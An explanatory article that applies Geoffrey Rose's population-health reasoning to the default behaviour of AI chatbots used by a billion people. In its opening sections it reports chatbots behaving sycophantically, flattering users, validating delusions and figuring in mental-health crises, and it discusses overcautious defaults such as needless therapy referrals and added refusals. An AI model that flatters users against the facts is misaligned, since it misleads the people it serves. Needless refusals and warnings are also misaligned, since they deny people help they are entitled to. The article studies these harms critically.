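# How small default choices in AI chatbots add up across hundreds of millions of users

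## Why does a chatbot's default behavior amount to a decision about a population?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write replies from enormous amounts of text. Many people never tell a chatbot how to behave. Its default behavior is what the model does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has asked for something different. The default determines how warm or blunt an answer is, how readily the model agrees with the user, when it suggests seeing a doctor or a therapist, and when it declines to help.

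A company that chooses a chatbot's default behavior chooses it for every user at once, much as a bread manufacturer chooses how much salt goes into every loaf. In a single conversation, defaults look like matters of style, and a slightly different setting would usually go unnoticed. But a family doctor who refers patients to specialists a little too often affects a few thousand people over a career, while a chatbot with the same tendency affects every user who brings up a symptom.

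### How a company sets a default

Most of a model's habits come from training. The model first learns to predict text, and its developer then trains it further on example conversations and on scores that favor some replies over others. Companies increasingly write down the habits they want, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates the spec's hard rules, which no user or developer can switch off, from its defaults, which are the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Tone and style are defaults that a user can shift just by writing in a certain way. Truthfulness is also a default, but OpenAI wants the model to depart from it only on an explicit instruction.

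Anthropic has a document written mainly for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses this document at several stages of training and has Claude generate training material from it.

A chatbot doesn't always learn to follow the rules written for it. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind its rules or teach something that contradicts them, and that some situations appear only once very large numbers of people are using the model. Training on a rule can also change behavior more broadly than its writers intended. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might then learn a broader tendency to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. The document presents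 this as its writers' current understanding of training and reports no measurement of it. Still, some defaults are clearly unintended. They reach every user anyway, and a company that knows about one and leaves it in place is making a choice for all of them.

The system prompt, added to the trained model, is a block of standing instructions that the company, or a business building on the model, places before each conversation. A user's saved preferences can adjust behavior further, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows personalization to change only the lowest tier of defaults, such as tone. Classifiers, which are separate programs that score a message or reply for signs of problems such as self-harm or weapons-making, can block the reply or bring up a helpline number. Classifiers and training together produce a refusal threshold, the estimated probability of misuse above which a model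 declines or limits its help.

How much the outer layers matter probably varies by subject. In 2026 Transluce, a research organization that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in a mental health crisis and 77 variants of leading models. For some of these models, it compared the consumer app with the version that developers pay to use. Apart from banners pointing to sources of help, the apps were not generally safer. In these conversations, at least, most of an app's behavior seems to come from the model.

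A chatbot's model runs on the company's servers, so when the company replaces it, users' next messages go to the new model without their installing anything. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made ChatGPT conspicuously sycophantic (prone to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant), took about a day to roll out. Updates can also improve a chatbot's behavior. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the change reduced responses that fell short of the company's own standard by 65 to 80 percent. A professional association would have to retrain its members one by one to change how they talk to distressed clients that much.

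### How many people, and what they ask

More than one billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a "collective" figure of 1.2 billion a week by late September, but it is unclear which products that includes, so the first figure is safer for ChatGPT alone. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 and passed one billion active users that July, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. More than half of active adult users write mainly in a language other than English, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, so a default chosen by a team in California reaches people in very different circumstances.

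OpenAI also publishes figures on what these people ask for, from a program that sorts a million messages a month by topic. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from the October 2026 release that practical guidance, which includes how-to questions, tutoring, and health and fitness, made up 28.1 percent of requests in September. Writing had fallen to 21.4 percent, and help with programming, mathematics and data analysis to 4.6 percent. Work-related requests made up 32.2 percent, down from 51.6 percent in July 2024. The sample covers adults on individual plans, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cautions that it probably understates business and technical use.

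Some of what chatbots tell people is advice with consequences. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT to decide, when no doctor is available, whether to wait for an appointment or seek emergency care.

An internal OpenAI document classes about 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as requests for life advice, The New York Times reported on November 29, 2026. An employee had given the document to the paper. Nearly half of those requests concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's model behavior team had reviewed the relationship advice and warned that it could heighten users' emotions, and that ChatGPT gave firm answers to unanswerable questions, such as whether a former partner will love them again.

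In the company's published research from 2025, advice on relationships and feelings, together with personal reflection, made up a much lower 1.9 percent of conversations, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*. The two figures are more than a year apart and use different categories, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth. Either share would still be a large number of conversations. If a billion people each had just one conversation a week, 1.9 percent would be 19 million conversations a week, and 15 percent would be 150 million.

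*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,000 prompts from two public collections and found that people increasingly handed subjective personal questions to chatbots between 2023 and 2026, younger users more than older ones. It also analyzed 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers donated from their chat histories. The volunteers were often unaware of how much they relied on chatbots for such questions, and voiced dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. The group is small, but the finding is a reason not to expect users to notice and report a slight change in the advice they get.

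### The basic sum

The reason for treating a default as a decision about a population comes down to one multiplication:

total effect = people × conversations per person × average effect per conversation

Take a default that makes a model side a little more readily with the user in a quarrel. The numbers here are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose that one billion people each discuss a quarrel with the chatbot twelve times a year. Suppose too that in each conversation the more agreeable default adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance that the user falls out for good with someone they would otherwise have made up with. Then

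1,000,000,000 × 12 × 1/100,000 = 120,000 lasting rifts a year.

For any one user, the added risk is about 1 in 8,300 over the year. A researcher who followed 10,000 users for twelve months would expect one extra rift among them, and couldn't distinguish it from the rifts that happen anyway.

This calculation can easily seem more impressive than it is, because the first two factors are enormous and fairly well known, while the third is tiny and usually a guess. If the third were actually 1 in a million, the total would be 12,000, and if it were zero, the total would be zero even with a billion users. The effect also has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise. Friends and family take sides too, so someone who would have heard "you're completely right" from a sister has lost little by hearing it from a chatbot.

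The sum also reflects a default's full effect only if the individual effects do not cancel out. The same agreeable default might encourage one user to abandon a good friendship and another to leave a partner who mistreats them. These effects could cancel out in the total even though both lives have changed, so a total near zero can include a great deal of harm to some people and a great deal of benefit to others.

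Multiplying the effect of one monthly conversation by twelve assumes that every conversation has the same effect and that each effect lasts until the end of the year. If the effect is a passing irritation, twelve conversations would cause twelve bad evenings but no lasting change. A habit, however, might grow stronger with each repetition. The number of conversations can also change, since OpenAI found that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start. Because the average is taken over conversations rather than people, the heaviest users also count the most. If they are the most easily swayed, an estimate based on typical users will be too low.

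### One model and a million advisers

Human advisers also have defaults, and they far outnumber chatbots. A million career counselors, for example, might each lean somewhat toward telling clients to quit their jobs or to stay. One counselor's error can be written as b + d, where b is a leaning the whole profession shares and d is that counselor's own. If the d's are independent, average out to zero across the profession, and have a typical size (standard deviation) of s, then the average error over n counselors with equal numbers of clients is b plus a remainder whose typical size is s/√n. For a million counselors, that remainder is a thousandth of s, so the personal leanings almost cancel out while b stays the same size.

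If a single model does all the counseling instead, its leaning, d, is the same in every conversation. Averaging over a billion users still removes whatever varies at random between conversations, such as how the question is worded or which words the model happens to pick. The model's leaning remains because no other counselor leans the opposite way to offset it. Statisticians call the random variation random error, which shrinks as cases accumulate, and the constant leaning bias, which does not. If s is ten percentage points, again purely for illustration, and b is zero, then across 100 million clients the million counselors would together give roughly 10,000 too many or too few recommendations to quit, while the model would give roughly ten million too many or too few.

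Variety among counselors keeps their advice as a whole from leaning in one direction and makes second opinions worth having, though it doesn't help the client who happens to get a bad counselor. Someone who asks the same model the same question again will usually get an answer with the same leaning.

A chatbot's errors are more widely shared than those of a human profession, but the difference is one of degree. Doctors who learned from the same textbook can all make the same mistake, and there is more than one chatbot. When Transluce measured how often models reinforced a simulated user's delusions or mania, the newest models did so in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, and three older ones in 69 to 82 percent. Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary use, but they show how much defaults can differ between models. A handful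 of models offers some variety, though far less than a million people do, and when a company replaces an old model with a new one, the rate changes for all of its users.

Companies have good reasons to want uniformity. OpenAI says one benefit of explicit rules is that they reduce variation across similar prompts, which makes behavior more predictable and easier to criticize. A company can also correct a uniform error everywhere with one update, if somebody finds it.

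### Small effects on everyone, grave effects on a few

The harms that have drawn the most attention are very different from the 120,000 unnoticed rifts. Reporters at The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died, one of them a teenager, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. These are only the cases journalists could find, and the count doesn't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI notes that most mental health evaluations have also focused on emergencies, which leaves ordinary conversations less well understood.

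A chatbot's default behavior raises two concerns. It may do each user so little harm that nobody notices, while the total across a billion people is large. The same default may also be harmless to nearly everyone but do grave harm to a few. For example, a model that suggests professional help at the faintest sign of distress may reach someone in danger, but it will also refer a very large number of people who wanted to talk about a bad week. Askell and colleagues hold that the risks of too much caution are as real as those of doing harm, so the extra referrals can't be treated as harmless. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose faced a similar problem with heart disease, where a doctor can treat the patients in most danger or a government can try to lower everyone's risk a little.

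## What did Geoffrey Rose show about preventing disease in whole populations?

Rose came to epidemiology from clinical practice and worked at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine. He set out his ideas on prevention in a 1981 paper on the lessons of cardiovascular disease, a 1984 lecture published the following year, and his 1992 book *The Strategy of Preventive Medicine*. He had noticed that the reason one person gets a disease and a neighbor doesn't may have little to do with why the disease is common where they both live.

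### Causes of cases and causes of incidence

Rose encouraged his medical students to ask why this patient got this disease at this time. Most medical researchers ask the same question. A case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't, and a cohort study follows a group for years to see who falls ill. Both methods identify the causes of cases by looking for differences between individuals. Rose wanted researchers to also look for the causes of incidence, which explain why new cases are frequent in one population and rare in another.

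Rose's best-known example compares the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two groups, Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied from man to man by about the same proportion in each group, and he thought the reasons were probably similar in both places and mainly genetic. But the whole distribution was higher in London. Hypertension (high blood pressure) was common among the civil servants and absent among the nomads. A researcher could find out exactly why one civil servant had higher pressure than another without learning why hypertension was so common in London.

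A study can detect a cause only if some of the people in it are more exposed to that cause than others. Rose pointed out that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, every standard method would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. The sick and the healthy would smoke the same amount, so only their inherited susceptibility would set them apart.

Rose also gave a real example from Scotland, where the water is soft everywhere and towns' death rates from cardiovascular disease show no relation to how soft their water is. Across the United Kingdom, where hardness varies much more, the correlation is strong, at 0.67. Rose said only that soft water was "possibly" harmful, but a study confined to Scotland could not have raised that suspicion.

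Comparisons between populations don't isolate the cause of a difference. Nomads and London civil servants differ in diet, weight, work and much else, any of which could have raised blood pressure in London. Migrants give firmer evidence that the cause lies in how people live, because they tend to acquire the disease rates of the country they move to even though their genes stay the same.

### Where most of the cases come from

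Rose's second point concerns numbers. He took figures on Down's syndrome, a genetic condition that becomes more likely as the mother's age rises:

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of all cases | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

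In 100,000 births, these rates give about 55 cases among the 78,000 babies of mothers under 30, and about 14 among the 1,000 babies of mothers aged 40 and over. The older mothers' risk is about 20 times as high, but there are 78 times as many younger mothers. A program limited to mothers of 40 and over would miss 87 percent of cases. Rose concluded that a large number of people at small risk may produce more cases than a small number at high risk, and he thought this was common.

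The table shows where cases occur, but not whether shifting a whole population would prevent them. To estimate that effect for blood pressure, Rose used data from the Framingham Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town. He estimated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would correspond to a fall of about 30 percent in the deaths attributable to blood pressure. This is a calculation, not a trial result, and it assumes that people whose pressure comes down will then have the same risk as people whose pressure was lower to begin with.

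In his 1992 book, Rose extended the idea from risk to disease itself. Norman, Hunter and Russell (2017), in *Linking high-risk preventive strategy to biomedical-industry market*, explain that he wanted doctors to ask how much of a disease a person has, not just whether they have it. Dementia, for example, ranges from no noticeable symptoms to severe disability. If illness is a matter of degree, the line between the sick and the healthy is partly a decision about when to step in, and people just below it are also part of the health problem.

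### Two strategies and the prevention paradox

The high-risk strategy finds the people most at risk and protects them. Rose saw several advantages in it. The treatment suits the person who gets it, and patients take it seriously. In one of his trials, his team screened about 20,000 London civil servants, chose roughly 1,500 smokers with other signs of risk, and gave a random half of them advice on quitting. Rose called the results excellent and thought it helped that the men knew they had a special reason to stop. Doctors also feel more comfortable intervening when a patient has a particular problem. Limited time and money go where the need is greatest. And if a treatment's side effects are much the same for everyone, its benefits outweigh them most in the people who have the most to gain.

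Rose's objections to the high-risk strategy were also practical. Screening costs money, has to be repeated, and tends to attract people already at low risk. It also finds many borderline cases for whom doctors have no suitable treatment. The strategy leaves the cause of the disease in place, so every generation needs the same protection. It often requires people to live differently from everyone around them, and a man whose workplace encourages heavy drinking is unlikely to respond to advice about his liver.

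Rose also complained that doctors are bad at predicting who will fall ill. In a British heart disease project, men who had both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors made up 2 percent of participants. Over five years, 22 percent of them had a heart attack, compared with 4 percent of all the men. Yet 78 percent of this high-risk group had no heart attack, and 88 percent of the heart attacks happened to other men.

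The population strategy tries to shift everyone's exposure a little. Rose called it radical because it addresses the underlying cause, and he thought its potential was often larger than people expected. It also suits the way people behave, because once food manufacturers have changed their recipes or not smoking has become normal, people need little willpower to keep the change going.

Its main drawback is what Rose called the prevention paradox: a measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person in it. Suppose a measure cuts the yearly risk of dying from some disease from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a country of 50 million people, that prevents 5,000 deaths a year, but each person's yearly risk falls by only 1 in 10,000, which hardly anyone would notice or go to much trouble for. Rose gave seat belts and immunization as examples.

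The paradox makes it hard to keep people interested. Someone whose death a measure prevents never finds out, so few patients are grateful for prevention. Rose knew doctors who enthusiastically began advising smokers to quit, then lost heart when only 5 or 10 percent did. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026) describes an "individualising pull" that draws money and political attention toward the people who seem most likely to benefit. *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* discusses the moral question of whether many tiny benefits can justify a policy.

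Some writers use "prevention paradox" to mean something different. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* (2022) uses it for the pattern in the Down's syndrome table, where most cases come from people at low or moderate risk. That pattern often occurs when a measure applied to everyone offers most people very little, but it doesn't have to. If a few people account for nearly all the cases, for example, such a measure still offers most people very little.

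Rose didn't think the strategies usually competed. He saw the high-risk strategy as a stopgap, needed as long as the causes of incidence were unknown or couldn't be controlled.

### Removing an exposure and adding a protection

When each person can expect only a small benefit, a small risk is enough to cancel it. Rose's example was a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for preventing heart disease. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications amounted to only about 1 in 1,000 a year. A seriously ill patient with a lot to gain might sensibly accept that risk, but among a million people who mostly would have stayed well anyway, it means about 1,000 deaths a year. Such a risk is also hard to detect, because a trial that gave the drug to 2,000 people for a year would probably cause about two deaths, too few to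 stand out from the deaths that would have happened anyway.

Rose therefore distinguished two kinds of population measure. One removes an abnormal exposure, such as tobacco smoke, polluted air or a recent change in diet. He thought there could be "some presumption of safety" for these measures because they return people to conditions closer to what human biology is used to. The other kind leaves the cause in place and adds something new that is meant to protect people, such as immunization, drugs or jogging. For these, Rose wanted the people promoting the measure to produce adequate evidence that it was safe.

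Adding a preventive measure can still be a very good idea, as immunization shows, but the burden of proof differs between adding something and removing it. *A conceptual framework for good preventive practices (or for quaternary prevention)* (2024) keeps this distinction, using the terms "reductive" and "additive," and finds both kinds among ordinary population measures.

The British doctor Iona Heath believes that doctors adopted Rose's argument but forgot his warnings. Heath (2006) writes in *Combating Disease Mongering* that drug treatment of healthy populations is an addition in Rose's sense, yet the ambition to shift everyone's risk has helped to justify it. She cites a study that found European heart guidelines would have classed 76 percent of adults in a Norwegian county as at increased risk.

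Norman and colleagues show how easily the benefits of such treatment can look bigger than they are. A drug that cuts the risk of death by 20 percent might lower it from 5 percent to 4 percent, so doctors must treat 100 people to prevent one death. If the risk starts at only 0.05 percent, they must treat 10,000. Advertisers can claim the same 20 percent reduction in both cases. Side effects are no rarer in healthier patients, so below some level of risk they outweigh the benefit.

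### Objections to Rose

Bruce Charlton criticized the theory itself in 1995. According to *Fundamental ideas and basic vocabulary*, a course page at the University of Massachusetts Boston, Charlton saw no direct evidence that the causes of individual cases differ from the causes of a population's rate. He objected to treating a population as if it were a patient. He also feared that Rose's program would involve the government in too many parts of people's lives.

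The first of these objections is right that there aren't two separate sets of causes in nature. Smoking caused individual cases of lung cancer and also explained why some countries had so much of it. Rose acknowledged this, noting that researchers could find the effect of cigarettes by comparing individuals because the populations they studied happened to contain similar numbers of smokers and nonsmokers. His distinction concerns what a study can detect, which doesn't depend on whether a population resembles a patient. The worry about government is political, and blood pressure data can't settle it. It applies more strongly to some measures than others, since limiting the salt that manufacturers add to bread is less intrusive than telling people what to eat.

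A more damaging objection is that doctors have become better at finding the people at risk. Rose compared the population strategy with treating everyone whose cholesterol was above a set level. Modern guidelines combine cholesterol with age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and other factors to estimate a person's overall risk. Manuel, Lim and colleagues (2006), in *Revisiting Rose*, tested what difference this makes, using health survey data on 6,760 Canadian adults. They estimated how many deaths from coronary heart disease each approach would prevent in Canada over ten years:

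| Approach | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|
| Lower everyone's cholesterol by 2% | 5,160 |
| Give statins to people with high cholesterol | 15,500 |
| Give statins to people at high overall risk | 35,800 |

The two programs for prescribing statins, which lower cholesterol, would treat similar numbers of people (11.1 percent and 12.9 percent of those surveyed), but the second would prevent more than twice as many deaths because it selects patients better. Two-thirds of the second program's patients had cholesterol below the old cutoff. Risk was also much more concentrated than Rose's argument suggests. More than half of Canadians aged 20 to 74 had less than a 0.1 percent chance of dying of coronary heart disease within ten years. They accounted for only 0.5 percent of the expected deaths, so lowering their cholesterol could save very few lives in that time.

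These figures don't show that the high-risk strategy is better, partly because they assume that every patient takes the drug as prescribed. If only 16 percent did, the best statin program would do no better than the 2 percent reduction for everyone. People who already had heart disease accounted for 35 percent of the predicted deaths, so part of the gain comes from treating existing disease. The estimates also cover only ten years, which leaves out any benefit a young person gets from decades of lower cholesterol. Manuel and colleagues chose not to say which strategy was better and recommended using both.

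Even for heart disease, the usual risk factors don't identify everyone who will develop it. Doyle, Furey and Flowers (2006), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, which borrows its title from Rose's 1985 paper, cite an analysis of more than 122,000 patients in which one in five men with coronary disease had none of the four conventional risk factors (smoking, hypertension, diabetes and high blood lipids). Prediction may be much worse for other diseases. Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, in *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high‐risk screening program* (2024), followed a population for 29 years. Most of the dementia cases came from people whom screening would have classed as normal risk, and most of the high-risk people never developed dementia.

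Rose's claim about numbers therefore holds for some diseases but not others, depending on how concentrated the risk is and how well it can be predicted. Current practice reflects this. According to *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* (2026), guidelines combine measures for the whole population with treatment for people above a certain estimated risk. But the people at highest risk aren't always the ones a treatment helps, as *The High-benefit Approach* (2025) points out.

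### Do population measures widen inequality?

In an earlier paper, Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin described a different problem, which they called the inequality paradox. A measure aimed at everyone may do the most for people already at low risk. For example, educated people with money and time are often the first to act on health advice. The average improves, but the gap between rich and poor grows. According to *Empirical design of population health strategies accounting for the distribution of population health risks* (2024), Frohlich and Potvin wanted additional programs for groups whose social circumstances put them at greater risk of many diseases at once.

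Lindsay McLaren and colleagues replied that Rose's strategy need not have this effect. They argued that a measure favors people with more resources only if it relies on each person to do something, rather than changing the conditions people live in. Rose's most radical proposals were meant to change those conditions. Frohlich and Potvin (2010), in *The importance of both for addressing social inequalities in health*, called the reply "a cogent response" to their paper.

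*Caries Preventive Interventions and Oral Health Inequalities* (2022), a review of programs to prevent tooth decay, lists fluoridated water, which reaches every child who drinks from the tap, among the measures that may narrow the gap in dental health between social groups. It lists one program that combined fluoride with education and toothbrushing among those that may widen the gap. But it also credits several programs of daily supervised toothbrushing in nursery schools with narrowing it. These programs also relied on children brushing their teeth, but an adult made sure that all of them did.

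The high-risk strategy can also widen inequality. Doyle and colleagues describe England's national program to help smokers quit, which beat its overall target but did poorly in many of the poorest areas, where smoking was most common. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities* (2010) argues for laws that change everyone's exposure, such as Denmark's ban on industrial trans fats. The epidemiologist Michael Marmot proposed a compromise called proportionate universalism, in which a program covers everyone but does more where disadvantage is greater.

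### What carries over to chatbots

Rose wrote about arteries and diets, so applying his ideas to chatbots is an analogy, and nobody has shown that conversations affect people the way cholesterol does. His point about what a study can detect carries over best, because it depends on logic rather than biology. If a chatbot is equally sycophantic toward all its users, a study that compares those users with one another may find that lonely or anxious people come to more harm. But it could easily miss the sycophancy's contribution, just as a study would miss the effect of cigarettes if everyone smoked. Some users talk to the chatbot far more than others, which gives researchers a little variation to study, but heavy users also differ from light users in other ways. Comparing different models, or the same model before and after an update, would be more informative.

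Rose's distinction between removing and adding is also useful here, though it fits chatbots less exactly. Sycophancy resembles an exposure that a company could remove. An added warning, a suggestion to see a therapist or a new refusal resembles a drug for healthy people. Nearly everyone who gets it would have been fine without it, so even a slight burden on each of them could outweigh the benefit to the few it protects. By Rose's standard, the company that adds it should have to show that it does more good than harm.

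There is less reason to presume that removing sycophancy from a chatbot is safe than there was for removing tobacco smoke. Conversation has no natural level of agreement to return to, whereas the natural level of smoke in the lungs is roughly zero, and some of what looks like flattery may be encouragement that a person needed. A company also has to retrain the model to remove sycophancy, which can change other behaviors, so the removal needs testing too.

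Improving a chatbot's defaults is easier than improving people's diets in one respect: users don't have to do anything to receive a better default, just as children don't have to do anything to get fluoride from the water. By contrast, the doctors who gave up on anti-smoking advice had to persuade their patients one at a time.

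## When does a small shift for everyone prevent more harm than help for those most at risk?

Whether a population strategy or a high-risk strategy prevents more harm depends mainly on the risk curve, which shows how the likelihood of harm changes with exposure. If risk rises slowly, most cases come from the many people with ordinary exposure, so a small shift for everyone prevents more. If it rises steeply, a small group can account for so many cases that helping that group prevents more, provided someone can identify its members.

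### The condition

Let x be a person's exposure, such as the amount of flattery someone gets from a chatbot in a month, and r(x) the risk of harm at that exposure. If N people use the chatbot and f(x) describes how exposure is distributed among them, then

total harm = N × average risk = N × ∫ r(x) f(x) dx.

Suppose a company lowers everyone's exposure by a small amount d. Each person's risk falls by about d times the slope of the risk curve at that person's exposure, so the total across N users falls by about N × d × average slope. People with ordinary exposure weigh heavily in this average because there are so many of them.

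Helping a high-risk group prevents a share of all cases equal to

share of cases in the group × share of the group found × effectiveness of the help.

For example, if a tenth of users account for 40 percent of cases, and a company finds half of those users and halves their risk, it prevents 10 percent of all cases (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). This assumes that the users it finds are typical of the group. If they are mostly people who would have sought help anyway, the figure is lower.

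The shift prevents more cases than the targeted help when

d × average slope ÷ average risk > share of cases × share found × effectiveness.

Nothing on the left side depends on finding anyone.

### A worked comparison

To put numbers into this condition, we need a specific curve relating exposure to risk. In a common choice, each extra unit of exposure multiplies the risk by the same factor. Logistic regression behaves this way when the harm is rare, and Clayton (2009) notes in *Prediction and Interaction in Complex Disease Genetics* that it became the usual method for predicting heart disease.

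Suppose exposure, x, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and risk is proportional to exp(bx), where b measures how steeply risk rises with exposure. One more standard deviation of exposure multiplies a person's risk by 2.7 if b is 1, and by 7.4 if b is 2.

The exposures of the people who come to harm then also form a bell curve, with the same spread but an average of b instead of 0. This is because the height of the original bell curve is proportional to exp(−x²/2), and

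exp(−x²/2) × exp(bx) = exp(b²/2) × exp(−(x − b)²/2).

About 2.3 percent of users are more than two standard deviations above the average. If b is 1, these users account for 16 percent of cases, because the cutoff is one standard deviation above the average case. If b is 2, they account for half, because the cutoff is at the average case.

Lowering everyone's exposure by 0.1 standard deviations multiplies every risk by exp(−0.1b). The table compares this shift with help that halves the risk of users in the top 2.3 percent:

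| Steepness (b) | Share of cases in the top 2.3% | Cases prevented by the shift | Cases prevented by help, if all are found | Cases prevented by help, if 60% are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 16% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 18.1% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 25.9% | 42.1% | 25.2% |

If the company finds everyone in the group, the help prevents more harm than the shift when b is above about 1.3. At a b of 2, the help prevents more only if the company finds at least 73 percent of the group. If it finds only 60 percent, the shift prevents more harm in every row, though only slightly more in the last.

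The result also depends on the sizes of the shift and the help, which are arbitrary. A shift of 0.2 would prevent 33 percent of cases at a b of 2, more than perfectly targeted help would. A company can also do both. At a b of 1, the shift and perfectly targeted help would together prevent about 17 percent of cases, almost the sum of their separate effects.

The shift affects far more people than the targeted help does for each case it prevents. Suppose a billion people use the chatbot, 1 in 1,000 would come to harm, and b is 1. The shift prevents about 95,000 cases, or one for every 10,500 users. The targeted help prevents about 79,000 cases among 23 million people, or one for every 290. If the new default did another kind of equally serious harm to 1 in 10,000 users, it would cause more harm than it prevented.

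Real risk curves vary in steepness. In data from the Framingham Study that Clayton analyzes, the 10 percent of people with the highest predicted risk of heart disease had 29.6 percent of the cases over five years, and the top 20 percent had 46.6 percent. Both figures match a b of about 0.75. The prediction combined several risk factors, and any one of them alone would usually give a flatter curve. Clayton writes that early hopes of preventing heart disease by treating only high-risk people "quickly foundered owing to inadequate prediction."

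An exposure can be a major cause of harm and still be a poor way to identify the people it will harm. *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, which examines scores that combine many small genetic differences, rates a test by the share of future cases it catches when it wrongly flags 5 percent of the people who stay well. It rates 15 percent as poor and 80 percent as good. In the worked example, exposure alone would catch about 26 percent of cases at a b of 1. Catching 80 percent would take a b of about 2.5, where each standard deviation of exposure multiplies the risk by 12.

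*On the utilization of polygenic risk scores for therapeutic targeting* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about imperfect predictors. It estimates that, for a rare condition, giving a highly effective treatment to the 5 to 20 percent of people at highest genetic risk could prevent between a fifth and a third of cases. Preventing half would require unrealistically accurate prediction.

### When some people are more vulnerable than others

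So far, users have differed only in how much exposure they have. They probably also differ in how easily it harms them, for example because some have a history of psychosis or nobody else to talk to. This can greatly change how a small shift for everyone compares with help for those most at risk.

Suppose that vulnerability also follows a bell curve, is unrelated to exposure, and multiplies a person's risk by exp(cv), where v is their vulnerability. The overall steepness is then the square root of b² + c². If b is 1 and c is 1.73, the steepness is 2, and the 2.3 percent of people at highest overall risk account for half of all cases. Halving their risk prevents 25 percent of cases, or 15 percent if the company finds only 60 percent of them. The shift still prevents only 9.5 percent, because it changes exposure but not vulnerability. Targeted help now prevents more cases than the shift if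 the company finds more than 38 percent of the group.

Similarly, Manuel and colleagues' Canadian estimates found that choosing statin patients by overall risk instead of cholesterol alone more than doubled the deaths prevented. This widened statin treatment's lead over a 2 percent reduction in everyone's cholesterol. They chose 2 percent because it matched the average decline over ten years in a study of 21 countries.

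The finding that the safer half of Canadians accounted for only 0.5 percent of expected deaths corresponds to an overall steepness of about 2.6 in the worked example. Age, which diet cannot change, presumably explains much of that steepness, since the survey included people from 20 to 74.

Vulnerability makes targeted help more effective only if the company can detect it. That is harder for a chatbot company than for a doctor, who can look up a patient's age and blood pressure.

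### Other comparisons of the two strategies

Side effects can matter more than the number of cases each strategy prevents. Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008), in *The relative merits of population based and targeted prevention strategies*, simulated more than 100 million Americans aged 30 or older with no history of cardiovascular disease. They estimated how many heart attacks, strokes and similar events four programs would prevent over five years:

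| Program | Events prevented |
|---|---|
| Mild measure for everyone, such as a health campaign | 0.75 million |
| Treatment for the 25% with the highest LDL ("bad") cholesterol | 0.79 million |
| Moderately intensive treatment for everyone | 1.87 million |
| Treatment for the 25% at highest overall risk | 1.56 million |

Treating everyone with the moderate measure prevented the most events, but it took treating 62 people to prevent each event, compared with 19 when treatment went to those at highest overall risk. Even slight side effects therefore gave targeting a large advantage. Less accurate risk predictions reduced this advantage only modestly. Zulman and colleagues concluded that a population strategy can be an excellent choice if the measure has almost no adverse effects.

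*Evaluating the impact of population and high-risk strategies* (2004) supported Rose's argument. It estimated that giving four kinds of drugs to the 6 percent of middle-aged British men at highest risk would prevent at most 11 percent of major cardiovascular disease, and treating the 26 percent at highest risk would prevent 34 percent. Lowering every man's long-term cholesterol and blood pressure by 10 percent could prevent 45 percent.

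The 45 percent figure includes a correction for noisy measurement. A single blood pressure reading may be taken on an unusual day, so men with very high readings usually have a long-term pressure closer to the average. Single readings therefore make men's blood pressures look more spread out than they are. The same difference in risk is spread over a wider range of pressures, so the risk curve looks too flat and the benefit of a shift too small.

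Manuel and colleagues objected that the study left out people who already had heart disease, and that a 10 percent fall in cholesterol across a whole population was optimistic because no community program they knew of had achieved that much. Much of the disagreement between the two studies is about how large a shift is possible. The population strategy looks weak if cholesterol falls by 2 percent, but very powerful if cholesterol and blood pressure both fall by 10 percent.

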